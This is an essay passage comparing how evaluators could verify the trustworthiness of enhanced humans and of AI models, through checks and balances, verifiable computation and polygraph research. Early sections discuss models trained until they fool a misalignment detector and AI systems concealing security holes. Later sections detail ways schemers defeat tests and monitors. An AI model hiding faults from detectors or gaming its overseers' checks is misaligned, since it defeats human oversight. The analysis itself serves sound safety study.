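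Even if enhanced people were harder to verify than AI, it would not follow that evaluators should trust AI more. Suppose that passing the test for people has a likelihood ratio of 1.58, and that passing the test for AI models, which includes reading their thoughts, has a ratio of 19. A pass then multiplies the odds of trustworthiness by a factor twelve times as large for a model as for a person. If an untested model has a 50% chance of being trustworthy, a pass raises that chance to 95%. An enhanced person who passes the weaker test also has a 95% chance of being trustworthy if a little over 92% of enhanced people are trustworthy to begin with.

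A lot therefore depends on the starting odds, which Millidge also addresses. He thinks the values people most want AI to have, such as selflessness, come mainly from culture and language, so AI models can learn them from text and being human gives no special access to them. He adds that past societies would be appalled by many of today's values, and he sees no reason why the values of enhanced people would not drift too. The argument about culture is weaker than the one about drift, because people can know a society's morals without caring about them, as the sociopaths in his second premise do. And if values come from culture, an enhanced child in an ordinary family would absorb them like everyone else.

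Retraining a model can make a test of its trustworthiness less reliable. Millidge says that developers who find a fault in a model can retrain it until the fault no longer appears, but concedes that they may end up with a model that fools the detector. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives a worked example. Suppose that 10% of models are trustworthy, and that a test passes 90% of those and 10% of the others. Out of a hundred models, nine trustworthy and nine untrustworthy ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being trustworthy. If developers discard every model that fails and start again with a different method, the one that eventually passes still has a 50% chance, and they need five or six attempts on average. If they instead train a model to pass, and a small change is enough to hide the fault, the chance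 probably stays at about 10%.

Rejecting candidates who fail an interview and interviewing others is like discarding an AI model and training a new one. If an institution instead coached the candidates who failed and interviewed them again, it would soon learn very little from the interview. Evaluators of people are less able to make this mistake because they cannot retrain a brain, although candidates can coach themselves. Rejecting candidates doesn't help if they all have the same fault, which could happen if the same genetic edit had raised their intelligence and reduced their concern for strangers.

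Millidge leaves out a drawback of exact copying. If evaluators are 99% confident in one AI model and run a hundred copies of it, there is a 1% chance that all hundred are untrustworthy. If they instead hire a hundred different people at the same confidence, and those people's loyalties are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one is disloyal, as in the earlier example, but almost no chance that most are. Copies are therefore safer than different people when a single traitor could do the damage, but riskier when it would take many acting together.

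## The view that no one's motives need to be verified

The optimists and Millidge disagree about how well an evaluator could find out what enhanced people want, but both assume that someone has to. On a third view, nobody has to, because an institution would treat every enhanced person as a possible schemer, give none of them enough power to do serious harm, and accept only work that ordinary people can check. Similarly, a bank buys a good safe instead of investigating its customers. The view comes from constitutional theory and computer science, and the people who developed it were not thinking about enhanced humans.

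### Supposing everyone a knave

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), repeats a maxim of political writers that whoever designs a constitution should assume every man is "a knave" who acts only from private interest. A good constitution makes the knave's greed and ambition serve the public. Without one, citizens' only security is the good will of their rulers, which Hume counts as no security at all.

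Hume thought the maxim "false in fact", because many people aren't knaves, but he gave two reasons for using it in politics. People act less honestly for a party than for themselves, because their own side will approve of whatever helps it. And a senate decides by majority, so if self-interest moves most of its members, it acts as if it had no honest ones. The first reason would apply strongly to a close-knit group of enhanced people who cared more about one another's opinion than about anyone else's. The case for the maxim is stronger still when one knave acting alone could cause a disaster.

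Hume's main example is the House of Commons, which he thought could have overpowered the rest of the government by using its sole power to grant the crown money to take the crown's powers one by one. He argues that it held back because the crown had many offices to give out and most members would have lost from a takeover. An institution might similarly restrain a group of enhanced people by controlling things each of them wants. But Hume adds that the crown also needed the help of the "honest and disinterested" members, so even his example doesn't work if every member is a knave.

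He also points out that checks work less regularly under a king or minister than in republics run by large assemblies, whose members can be presumed "nearly equal in capacity and virtue". A king or minister may have more or less ambition, ability and courage than the last one, so the same legal powers can be too great in one person's hands and too small in another's. An enhanced person in a post designed for ordinary people would be an extreme case, because she would have the same authority as her predecessor but could do much more with it.

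James Madison wrote in Federalist 51, one of the essays published in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the US constitution, that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. He argued that each branch needs both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others, so that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Because he expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, he wanted to split it into two houses with different elections and powers.

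An institution could similarly split its enhanced people into one team that designs and another that it pays only to find faults. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes a version of this in which developers would reward several AI systems solely for finding and patching security holes, and each would do well only by finding holes the others had missed. A system that kept a hole secret for later use would lose its reward, and a rival might report the hole anyway.

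Madison thought that character mattered even with rivalry as a check. In Federalist 57, which most historians attribute to him, he says that a constitution should first find rulers with the wisdom to see the common good and the virtue to pursue it, and then take precautions to keep them virtuous in office. According to the National Constitution Center, Alexander Hamilton took the knave maxim directly from Hume's essay. But Zubia (2026), in *Beyond Hume*, calls the now common picture of a "Humean Madison" misleading, though he accepts that Madison looked to Hume for insight on factions.

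Vetting and the division of power also support each other. In the earlier example, a laboratory hired a hundred people, each with an independent 1% chance of being disloyal, and had a 63% chance of hiring at least one traitor. If the laboratory separates duties so that every dangerous task takes two people, it is in danger only if at least two are disloyal, and the chance of that is 26%. If the task takes three people, the chance is 8%. The conspirators would also have to find one another without approaching a loyal colleague by mistake. But the two lower figures assume that a schemer needs other schemers. If an enhanced schemer can persuade loyal but less intelligent colleagues that the dangerous step is harmless, one disloyal person is enough, and the chance returns to 63%.

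### When loyalty pays

In *Liberal distrust*, Russell Hardin (2002) finds the same attitude at the start of political and economic liberalism. Early liberals objected to states that gave some people economic advantages by restricting others, and in his account this hostility led to an American constitution whose main purpose was to restrict government.

Hardin's account of trustworthy individuals also does without good will. He describes them as people with an interest of their own in keeping a relationship going. He calls this encapsulated interest because you "encapsulate my interests in your own", a phrase that InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes from his book *Trust and Trustworthiness*. In *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, Farrell reports the philosopher Lawrence Becker's objection that trust of this kind is indistinguishable from knowledge and power, though Farrell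 thinks Becker oversimplifies. An institution that wants to do without good will might see what Becker describes as an advantage.

The theory implies a simple condition. Someone who cares only about their own interests will stay loyal if

chance that a betrayal comes to light × value of the relationship > gain from the betrayal

Suppose that an enhanced researcher's position is worth $20 million to her over her career, and that betrayals are discovered 90% of the time. She then expects to lose $18 million by betraying her employer, so she will refuse to do it for any smaller gain. If she is clever enough to reduce the chance of discovery to 10%, she expects to lose only $2 million, and her employer would have to make the position worth $180 million to deter her as strongly as before. If the employer had overlooked some of what she could gain from a betrayal, the position would have to be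 worth even more.

The condition fails altogether when the relationship is about to end or she no longer needs it. A team that builds the first safe superintelligence might be in that position the day it finishes, since whoever controls such a system has little need for an employer. Self-interest would therefore protect the institution through years of ordinary work but protect it least at the most dangerous moment.

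Hardin (2004) also observed that very small, close societies punish free riders, so that moral commitment and self-interest both favour cooperation. In larger societies, he thought, people probably need some regulation of their dealings with those they don't know well. A few dozen enhanced colleagues would be a small, close society, but their sanctions would protect the group, and outsiders would benefit only if their interests matched the group's.

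### Checking the work instead of the worker

Computer scientists have a more exact way to do without trust. For some kinds of work, checking whether an answer is right takes much less effort than anyone would need to produce it, so it doesn't matter who did the work or why.

The standard example is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and to multiply two matrices A and B, one combines every row of A with every column of B. If both have a thousand rows and a thousand columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. Suppose that a brilliant stranger hands over a table C and claims that it equals AB. Repeating the whole calculation would make the stranger's help pointless. In 1977 the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a shortcut:

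1. The checker flips a coin for each column of C and writes down the results as a list, r, of zeros and ones.
2. The checker multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result.
3. The checker multiplies C by r.
4. If the two final lists differ, C is wrong. If they are the same, C passes this round.

Each round takes at most three million multiplications, because multiplying a table by a single list takes much less work than multiplying two tables. To see how the test catches an error, suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the stranger gives the last number as 51. The coins can land in four equally likely ways.

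| Coin flips r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error caught |

In general, a wrong answer passes a round with probability at most one half. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry d, in some column j. The test misses the error only if every entry of D × r is zero. In the row that contains d, the entry of D × r is a sum that depends on the other coins, plus d if coin j came up one. If that entry is zero when coin j is zero, it is d when coin j is one. So however the other coins fall, at most one of the two results for coin j can hide the error.

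The coin flips in each round are independent, so a wrong answer passes all twenty rounds with probability at most (1/2)^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. A right answer always passes. Passing twenty rounds therefore has a likelihood ratio of more than a million in favor of the answer being right. The checker does at most 60 million multiplications instead of a billion.

Repeated tests of a person's loyalty lack this independence. In Freivalds' test, the randomness comes from the checker's coin flips, which a cheat can't predict, however intelligent they are. But the test works only if the cheat hands over C before the checker flips the coins. If the stranger in the example knew that the flips would be (1, 0), they could put anything in the second column and pass. An auditor who announces which accounts she will inspect has the same problem. A checker of enhanced people would therefore have to keep the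 coin flips secret and use a computer that none of those people could tamper with.

### A weak checker and a far stronger prover

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which the checker can also ask questions. A familiar illustration uses two balls, identical except that one is red and the other green. A colour-blind man doubts his friend's claim that they differ. He shows his friend the balls, puts them behind his back and flips a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then he shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess, and would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly twenty times in a row, so twenty correct answers make the man almost certain that the balls differ.

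In an interactive proof, a prover tries to convince a checker that a statement is true. The checker has limited time and can flip coins, while the prover may have unlimited computing power. The proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the checker of a true statement, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince the checker of a false one, except with a tiny probability. Because soundness covers provers of any ability, it protects the checker even against someone far more intelligent.

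In 1990 Adi Shamir proved which problems this method can handle, a result written as IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose answers a checker can verify by questioning a prover. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a board game that must end within a limited number of moves. Nobody knows a general way to write a short proof of such a claim, because the proof would have to cover every possible reply by the opponent, but a prover can convince a checker by answering questions.

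Shamir built on a method called the sum-check protocol. In a small example, the values of 2x + 3y + xy for the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1 add up to 0 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 11, but a dishonest prover claims that the total is 12.

1. The checker asks for the total with x left open. The true answer is 5x + 3, which gives 3 + 8 = 11 when x is 0 and then 1. To defend 12, the prover must lie, for instance with 6x + 3, which gives 3 + 9.
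2. The checker picks a random number for x, say 7. The false answer gives 45, so the prover must now defend that figure, although the true one is 38.
3. The checker asks for the formula with x = 7 and y left open. The true answer is 14 + 10y. To reach 45, the prover must lie again, perhaps with 14 + 17y, which gives 14 + 31.
4. The checker picks a random number for y, say 5. The false answer gives 99. The checker puts x = 7 and y = 5 into the original formula, gets 64 and rejects the claim.

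The prover escapes detection only if one of the random numbers is a point where the lie and the truth agree. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the checker picks from a million numbers, the prover's chance of escaping over both rounds is at most about two in a million, whatever lies the prover tells. With two variables, the checker might as well add up the four values, but with a hundred, the sum would have more than 10³⁰ terms and the conversation would still take only a hundred rounds.

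Goldreich (2025) says that interactive proofs, which add randomness and interaction, "seem" much more powerful than ordinary proof-checking. The caution is necessary because nobody has proved that the gain is real for every kind of problem. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* notes that the early constructions also require a great deal of computing from the prover, which limits their use. An enhanced person would be much cleverer than the checker but would still have limited computing power, so they might know that a claim was true without being able to carry out the proof. For narrower classes of problems, researchers have since designed systems that require much less work from an honest prover.

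### Work that nobody can state formally

All these methods start from a claim that both sides can write down exactly. Most of what an institution would want from enhanced people can't be stated that precisely. "This policy will prevent a war" and "this AI will stay safe when it is more powerful than we are" contain no formula to test at random points.

| Work | What ordinary people can check | What they must take on trust |
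|---|---|---|
| Matrix product | The whole answer, by Freivalds' test | Nothing about the answer |
| Formal proof of a theorem | Every step, by computer | That the theorem means what they think it means |
| New drug | Benefits and common side effects, by trials | Absence of rare or very late harm |
| Policy or strategy | Results, often years later | That another choice would have been worse |
| Design for a safe superintelligence | Proofs about parts of it, and tests on weaker systems | That the full system will be safe |

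Designing a safe AI is the hardest case for this view, and also the main reason some people want enhanced researchers. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Soares and Yudkowsky argue that the problem shouldn't be left to AI because humanity has no way to check whether an AI's proposal for making superintelligence safe would work. But if people cannot check an AI's proposal, they cannot check the same proposal from an enhanced person either, so Soares and Yudkowsky need the enhanced people to be trustworthy.

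Enhanced researchers might prove that a design has some property P, and a computer could check the proof. Somebody would still have to decide whether P amounts to safety. If the definition of P leaves something out, a schemer could build a harmful system that satisfies it, and an honest researcher could do the same by accident. But judging a one-page definition is much easier than judging a ten-thousand-page design, so the effort would be worthwhile even though some trust would still be needed.

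Checking people's work also doesn't reveal what they withhold. An enhanced researcher who notices a fatal flaw in a colleague's design and says nothing has submitted no false answer, and neither has one who takes ten years to cure a disease they could have cured in one. Rival teams would help uncover concealed flaws, because each gains by exposing the other's, but ordinary people would then have to decide who is right. Karnofsky warns that such a debate could quickly become too hard for people to judge. He thinks it is "genuinely uncertain" whether the eight-year-old heir could work out the truth if one applicant accused another of deceiving the child.

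### What supporters would have to show

Supporters would first have to show that an institution can enforce its limits when a much more intelligent person is looking for gaps in them. The best evidence is how well real safeguards have worked against insiders, people who could misuse their authorised access, although those insiders had ordinary intelligence.

They would also have to show that enough valuable work is checkable. A laboratory that accepted only matrix products and formal proofs would have little to fear from its enhanced staff, but it would lose their judgment about which problems to work on and which designs are dangerous. The more it used that judgment, the more it would depend on their honesty. How much vetting people need therefore depends on the job, and a mathematician whose proofs are checked by computer needs much less than an adviser to a head of government.

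Someone must also run the checks. Brennan (2000), in *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem*, links Hume's maxim to the question of who will guard the guardians, and treats that question as the central problem in designing institutions. Enhanced staff may fool guards who are ordinary people. If the guards are also enhanced, the institution has to ask the same questions about them, although it could give them less power, for example by letting them veto a design but not build one.

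Supporters could start testing the view now, without any enhanced people. An institution could ask leading specialists to submit designs in their own field, some with a deliberately hidden flaw, and see how many of the flaws less expert reviewers find using the proposed procedures. Reviewers with a year's training could review designs by specialists with twenty years' experience, and the institution could then widen the gap to see how quickly the detection rate falls. The result would not show what happens at a gap of 50 IQ points, since expertise and intelligence are different things. But if reviewers missed half the flaws even with a small gap in expertise, an institution could hardly justify ignoring its designers' motives.

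## What the polygraph can and cannot detect

An institution that cannot check everything its enhanced staff do has to judge the people as well as the work, and it might use a polygraph to help. A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the electrical conductance of the skin while a person answers yes-or-no questions. According to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), examiners believe that these bodily responses tend to be stronger when people lie, and they infer deception by comparing a person's responses to different questions. The Council, an advisory body of American scientists, reviewed the evidence mainly to find out how well the method works for screening government employees, which is much the same use an evaluator of enhanced people would want to make of it.

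### Asking about guilt and asking about knowledge

Most examiners use the comparison question test. The examiner mixes relevant questions, such as whether the person took a certain file home yesterday, with comparison questions, such as whether they have ever stolen anything small from work. The comparison questions ask about minor wrongs that nearly everyone has committed, and the examiner leads the person to deny them. In theory, an innocent person worries more about the comparison questions, while a guilty person worries more about the relevant ones. If the relevant questions produce the stronger responses, the examiner concludes that the person is probably lying.

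In *The Polygraph*, a recent podcast debate from CREST, a British centre for security research, the psychologist Aldert Vrij says the test's weak point is that an innocent person accused of murder may react more strongly to the accusation than to a question about having once hurt somebody. To prevent this, the examiner must convince the person that admitting the smaller offence would make them a suspect. Vrij says the British Psychological Society opposed polygraph testing because it involves this deception. An enhanced examinee who had read how the test works would be hard to deceive.

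The concealed information test looks for recognition of a crime's details instead of guilt. Suppose a burglar came in through a balcony and the police have told nobody. The examiner lists six possible ways in and watches which one produces the strongest response. Someone who knows nothing about the burglary has no reason to react more to the balcony than to the kitchen door, so they react most to the balcony about one time in six. The chance of reacting most to every right answer falls to one in 36 with two such questions and one in 7,776 with five. The examiner can therefore make a false accusation very unlikely by asking more questions, provided there are enough secret details and no innocent person has heard them.

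The concealed information test protects the innocent, but a guilty person who never noticed the details, or does not react to them, still passes. *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) points out that in the few field studies of the method, it missed many guilty people. Real crimes also rarely leave suitable details. Even in Japan, the only country where police use the test widely, examiners give about 5,000 a year, enough to cover 0.6% of the criminal cases investigated in 2018.

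Employee screening usually isn't prompted by a particular incident, so the examiner has no secret detail to ask about. An institution could perhaps create one by putting a distinctive fact, such as an invented project name, in a file that no enhanced employee has permission to open, and later testing whether any of them recognise it. A reaction would suggest that the person had opened the file or talked to someone who had. The method is speculative, since a clever thief might guess that the file was bait. It would also miss a disloyal person who had not yet broken any rule.

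### How well it works in experiments

The National Research Council found 57 studies good enough to use, all about specific incidents. In most, researchers told some volunteers, often students, to commit a mock crime and then deny it. The committee gave each study an accuracy index, the chance that a randomly chosen liar's chart looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truth-teller's. An index of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory data and 0.89 across seven sets from real investigations. Concealed information tests did slightly better than comparison question tests (0.88 against 0.85), but the difference could be due to chance.

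These results are well above guessing, but they varied widely. In studies where about 10% of truthful people failed, the test caught between 43% and 100% of the liars. The committee could explain little of this variation, even after considering factors such as the type of test, the size of the study and who paid for it. It also judged most of the relevant research too weak for the main American science agencies to have funded.

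The committee thought that real accuracy was lower than these figures. Volunteers in laboratory studies have little to lose, and everyone in those studies agrees on what counts as a lie. In real investigations, researchers usually learn who was guilty from a confession, and the test itself helps to produce confessions. Suppose that an examiner flips a coin instead of using a polygraph in 400 cases, each with two suspects, one of them guilty. She tests the suspects one at a time in random order, and stops to interrogate the first one who "fails". The guilty always confess under interrogation and the innocent never do. She would get about 150 confessions, and in those cases the coin would have been right about every suspect she tested.

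- In 100 cases the guilty suspect comes first, fails and confesses.
- In 50 cases the innocent suspect comes first and passes, and then the guilty one fails and confesses.
- The other 250 cases end without a confession, so no researcher can tell whether the coin was right.

If a coin flip decided each polygraph result, a researcher who studied only the cases solved by confession could find 150 guilty people who failed and 50 innocent people who passed. The coin would appear to be right every time. Real confessions don't separate the cases this neatly, and real examiners do better than a coin, so the example shows only that a high accuracy score in such a study is weak evidence.

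Another problem with screening is that the examiner must ask general questions, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information to someone without authorisation. An honest employee may wonder whether a careless remark to a spouse counts. Among acceptable studies of screening tests, the most favourable found an accuracy index of 0.90 for the Test of Espionage and Sabotage, used at the US Department of Energy. But the researchers questioned truthful people who failed, looked for innocent explanations, and dropped some of them from the results. They made no similar search among the liars, which made the test look more accurate than it was.

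Several screening studies also found that examiners could not reliably tell which question a liar had answered falsely. If the examiner then asks about the wrong subject, the liar can satisfy them by confessing to something trivial. An enhanced schemer would probably quickly see how to exploit this.

### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

Even a fairly accurate test performs poorly when it is used to find something rare. The National Research Council imagined 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than it expected in the field. Examiners choose how strong a response counts as failing. If they set the threshold to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. If they set it so that only 39 loyal employees fail, they catch two spies.

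The National Research Council contrasted this with 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. The table's figures for suspects use the same error rates.

| Who takes the test | Threshold | Guilty people who fail | Innocent people who fail | Share of those failing who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies | Strict | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies | Lax | 2 | 39 | 5% |
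| 10,000 suspects, 5,000 of them guilty | Strict | 4,000 | About 800 | 83% |
| 10,000 suspects, 5,000 of them guilty | Lax | 1,000 | About 20 | 98% |

The accuracy of the machine and the examiners is the same in all four rows. A detective can reasonably take a failed test seriously because she already had grounds for suspecting the person, but a security officer who has tested everybody in the building can't. For half of the employees who failed the strict test to be spies, no more than about one loyal employee in 1,250 could fail, but in the Council's example about one in six does.

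The lax threshold classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly, but clearing everyone without a test would be correct for 99.9% of them.

These error rates also let us compare the polygraph with the tests discussed at the start. At the strict threshold, 20% of disloyal people pass. A pass has a likelihood ratio of about 4.2 and raises confidence that a candidate is loyal from 99% to 99.8%. At the lax threshold, 80% of disloyal people pass, the ratio is about 1.25, and confidence rises only to 99.2%.

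A polygraph would be more useful if disloyalty were common among enhanced people. If one in ten were disloyal, as in Millidge's footnote about sociopaths, a pass at the strict threshold would raise confidence in someone's loyalty from 90% to about 97%, and more than a third of those who failed would be disloyal. Spies are rare among government employees (the Council mentions one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history), but nobody knows how common disloyalty is among enhanced people. All the polygraph figures also assume the optimistic accuracy index of 0.90.

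False alarms would do serious harm to a small staff that can't be replaced. Of a hundred loyal enhanced researchers, about 16 would fail the strict test. If the institution repeated the test every year and the results were independent, only 42% of the loyal researchers would get through five years without failing. In practice the results would not be fully independent, because some people are consistently more anxious than others, so fewer people would fail, but they would fail repeatedly.

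Doctors use imperfect screening tests too, but they usually have a more accurate test for patients who screen positive. The Council noted that there is no such follow-up test for the polygraph. It advised agencies that insist on polygraph screening to treat a failure only as a reason for a detailed investigation, never as grounds for dismissal. In the example, the agency would have to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies.

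### The argument since 2003

Charles Honts, lead author of the 2021 meta-analysis, has studied the comparison question test since 1980 and is one of its best-known defenders. He and his colleagues pooled 138 datasets containing about 11,000 decisions. Their main measure, the detection efficiency coefficient, is the correlation between whether people were guilty and whether examiners judged them deceptive, undecided or truthful. It would be 1 if examiners were always right and 0 if they were guessing. The pooled value was 0.69, which Honts and his colleagues convert to an accuracy index of 0.91. In eleven studies near the middle of the range, examiners were right in 86% of the cases they decided.

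The team also found that the test worked better when people had more to lose. The correlation was 0.61 in experiments with no reward for passing, 0.65 in experiments with some reward, and 0.76 in real cases. They take this as a reply to critics who say that laboratory results don't apply outside the laboratory. However, the difference between the two kinds of experiment was not statistically significant, so the trend depends mostly on the real cases, where confessions may have inflated the correlation.

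Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, had already argued that the research had improved little since 2003 and that the error rate was still unknown. They also accused the test's supporters of misrepresenting the Council's review. The Council's figures are easy to misread. In the CREST debate, the forensic psychiatrist Don Grubin says that the Council reported 80 to 90% accuracy for single-issue tests, but the figures were values of the Council's accuracy index, which it warned do not translate into a percentage of correct results.

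Honts and colleagues answer that Iacono and Ben-Shakhar rely on a thought experiment, similar to the coin example, that has untenable assumptions and no data behind it. They add that none of the 42 peer-reviewed field studies in their collection has as many false positives as true positives. This reply is weak because a study that counts only cases solved by confession would show the same pattern even if the test were poor. Two field studies support their case better. These determined guilt from paired tests instead of relying on confessions in the usual way, and found correlations of 0.72 and 0.80, no lower than the average for field studies. But two studies are not many, and critics dispute the method.

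Both sides have a stake in the debate. Honts and Mark Handler are licensed examiners who testify as expert witnesses. Handler also edits a polygraph journal, and he worked for Converus, which sells lie-detection technology, when Honts and colleagues published the paper. Gershon Ben-Shakhar has done much of the research on the rival concealed information test. William Iacono has criticised the comparison question test for decades. According to the University of Minnesota's *Wait, What?*, Iacono and David Lykken, who invented the concealed information test, published an influential survey in 1997 in which most scientists thought polygraph lie detection theoretically unsound. *Lie Detection*, a review article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, takes a middle position. It concludes that physiological methods do better than people watching for nonverbal signs, who can barely detect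 lies, but fall well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

This dispute has limited bearing on vetting because Honts and colleagues excluded broad pre-employment screening from their analysis. Even if they are right about criminal suspects, their figure of 0.69 does not apply to a candidate whom nobody suspects of anything in particular. Vrij ranks tests that do not concern a specific incident lowest among polygraph methods. Grubin defends such tests mainly for the information people disclose, which does not show that examiners can tell who is lying.

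Governments have nonetheless kept using the polygraph. In *Psychology and the lie detector industry*, Iacono (2024) reports that US law now prohibits most screening by private employers, while screening of government employees has increased. He blames the lack of reform largely on the government's unwavering support for the test. Britain uses the polygraph to supervise released offenders, at first those convicted of sexual offences and now also some convicted of terrorism or domestic abuse.

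Much also depends on how an agency turns charts into decisions. Honts, who defends the test, has nevertheless criticised the FBI for treating inconclusive results as signs of deception. From government data, he estimated that only 17% of innocent people would avoid interrogation under its rules. An institution that feared enhanced people could easily end up with similar rules, because letting a schemer through would seem much worse than upsetting a loyal researcher.

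### Examinees who prepare

The accuracy figures above come mostly from people who had never taken a polygraph test or learned how to defeat one. Much of the evidence that countermeasures, the things examinees do on purpose to change the result, work comes from Honts and his colleagues, who also defend the test. The National Research Council summarises a series of experiments in which these researchers trained volunteers very briefly and then tested them about a mock crime. Trained liars were substantially less likely to fail than untrained ones, on both the comparison question test and the concealed information test. In the best-known experiment, published by Honts, David Raskin and John Kircher in 1994, about half of the trained liars beat the test.

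Examiners commonly say they can spot countermeasures. One early experiment supported this claim, but examiners did poorly in the later ones. Some equipment can pick up particular kinds of countermeasure, but the Council found little evidence on how well it works in general and no research on whether training would help examiners notice countermeasures.

Other laboratories obtained mixed results, and some found that countermeasures had weak effects. All the experiments used mock crimes, so nobody knows whether countermeasures work better or worse when a career or a prison sentence is at stake. In some studies, innocent people who tried countermeasures became more likely to look deceptive, and agencies may treat a suspected attempt like a failed test.

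The Council considered the lack of any study of highly motivated people with extensive training in countermeasures the most important gap in the research. It asked federal agencies for classified studies of countermeasures but found none. It thought foreign intelligence services would probably try to train their agents to pass, and some Cold War spies did pass while working for the other side.

Honts and colleagues accept that the polygraph is vulnerable to countermeasures, but say the same is true of any test on which people have something to gain, including IQ tests. The comparison with IQ tests favours the critics, because people can easily fake a low IQ score but not a high one, whereas countermeasures can produce the polygraph result that liars want.

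Suppose that training raised the share of disloyal people who pass the strict test from 20% to 50%, and that loyal people passed as often as before. The likelihood ratio of a pass would fall from 4.2 to 1.7. An evaluator who was 90% confident in a candidate should then become 94% confident after a pass, instead of 97%. If she did not know about the training, she would give the pass too much weight.

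### A machine that frightens people

An inaccurate test can still be useful if people believe in it. Some spies may not apply for a job that requires a polygraph, and some employees may confess to a security breach because they expect the machine to expose them. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably had some value of this kind, but distinguished this from accuracy. It found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with a fake one they believe is real.

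The clearest claims for this use come from Britain. In the CREST debate, Grubin describes a comparison in which probation areas using the polygraph obtained about five times as many new and relevant disclosures from sex offenders as areas not using it. He says an earlier pilot study uncovered, for example, active grooming of children. Vrij agrees that testing produces more disclosures but says it has had no effect on reoffending. He adds that whichever interview comes last is likely to yield something new, and that a person who fails may make a small admission to satisfy the examiner while hiding something more serious.

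Neither man is talking about people who understand the polygraph better than the examiner does. The polygraph deters people only as far as they believe in it, and an enhanced researcher could read the Council's review in an afternoon. She might still be deterred, because even a mediocre test has some chance of catching her and she cannot be sure what else the examiner knows. But she would estimate her risk of being caught instead of assuming the machine could read her mind, and the more accurate her estimate, the less the institution would gain from the polygraph's reputation.

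The polygraph's reputation may also mislead the institution. The Council worried that security officials would trust the test too much and relax other precautions once an employee had passed. This would be especially dangerous with an enhanced person, because the precautions most likely to be relaxed, such as restricting access and watching for thefts, do not depend on anyone outsmarting her in an interview.

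### An examinee abler than any studied

The Council's survey of differences between examinees covers anxiety, psychopathy, gender, race and several other characteristics, but not intelligence. It found no consistent effect of personality, and three studies found that psychopaths' deception was no harder to detect than other people's, although the research was too limited to rule out such effects. Conclusions about enhanced people are therefore inferences from how the tests work.

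The Council concluded that people can consciously alter every response the polygraph measures. It saw enough evidence to worry that they might learn to beat the test this way, though it could not tell from the research whether training had a good chance of success. Intelligence does not obviously give a person control over sweating and heart rate, but if that control can be learned, faster learners might well acquire it sooner. A clever person would also find it easier to work out the purpose of each question and to interpret it so that a false answer was almost true.

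The concealed information test might be harder to beat. It depends on recognition, and a person with an excellent memory would be more likely to recognise a name they had seen. One experiment found that people who had been drunk during a mock crime were harder to detect, perhaps because they remembered less of it, but another found no such effect. Countermeasures have worked against this test too, so any advantage would be partial.

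Honest enhanced people might also have trouble with the test. The Council cites evidence that truthful people who belong to stigmatised groups, or who are believed to be guilty, can show the same responses as liars. The same could happen to enhanced people if the public feared them and their examiners expected them to scheme. A clever and scrupulous person might also think of many ways in which a vague question could apply to her. Extra intelligence could therefore raise both the share of loyal people who fail and the share of disloyal people who pass, and either change would make a pass weaker evidence of loyalty.

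Researchers could find out a good deal now with volunteers of ordinary and very high ability:

1. They would measure the intelligence of all volunteers and examiners, so that they could study the gap between the two as well as the volunteer's own score.
2. They would randomly assign half of the volunteers to break a rule and hide it, and the rest to follow the rule, and pay everyone a large sum for passing.
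3. They would give some volunteers in each group several weeks to prepare, and the others no time at all.
4. Examiners who did not know who was who would test everybody, with permission to look for countermeasures.

The study would mainly measure how the share of liars who pass changes with ability, separately for those who had prepared and those who had not. If the share rose only among the prepared, the danger would come from learning, and an institution might reduce it by keeping its methods secret and testing rarely. If the share did not rise at all, even among the most gifted volunteers, the polygraph would deserve more confidence than it does now. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40% between two ability groups, the researchers would need about 80 liars in each. The median laboratory study in the Council's review had 48 participants in total.

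Even a large study would cover only the natural range of intelligence. Once enhancement existed, the institution could extend the study by asking recruits to lie about agreed trivial facts before and after each increase and checking whether examiners still caught them. Loyal recruits would have every reason to cooperate, but a disloyal recruit could let the examiners catch her practice lies and use her skill only on the lie that mattered, which would help persuade them that the polygraph still worked on her.

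## Interviews, psychological tests and newer lie detectors

Evaluators who distrust the polygraph usually interview the candidate and decide for themselves whether to believe them. Psychologists have often tested how well people can do this by asking some volunteers to lie and others to tell the truth, then asking strangers to identify the liars.

### Watching and listening

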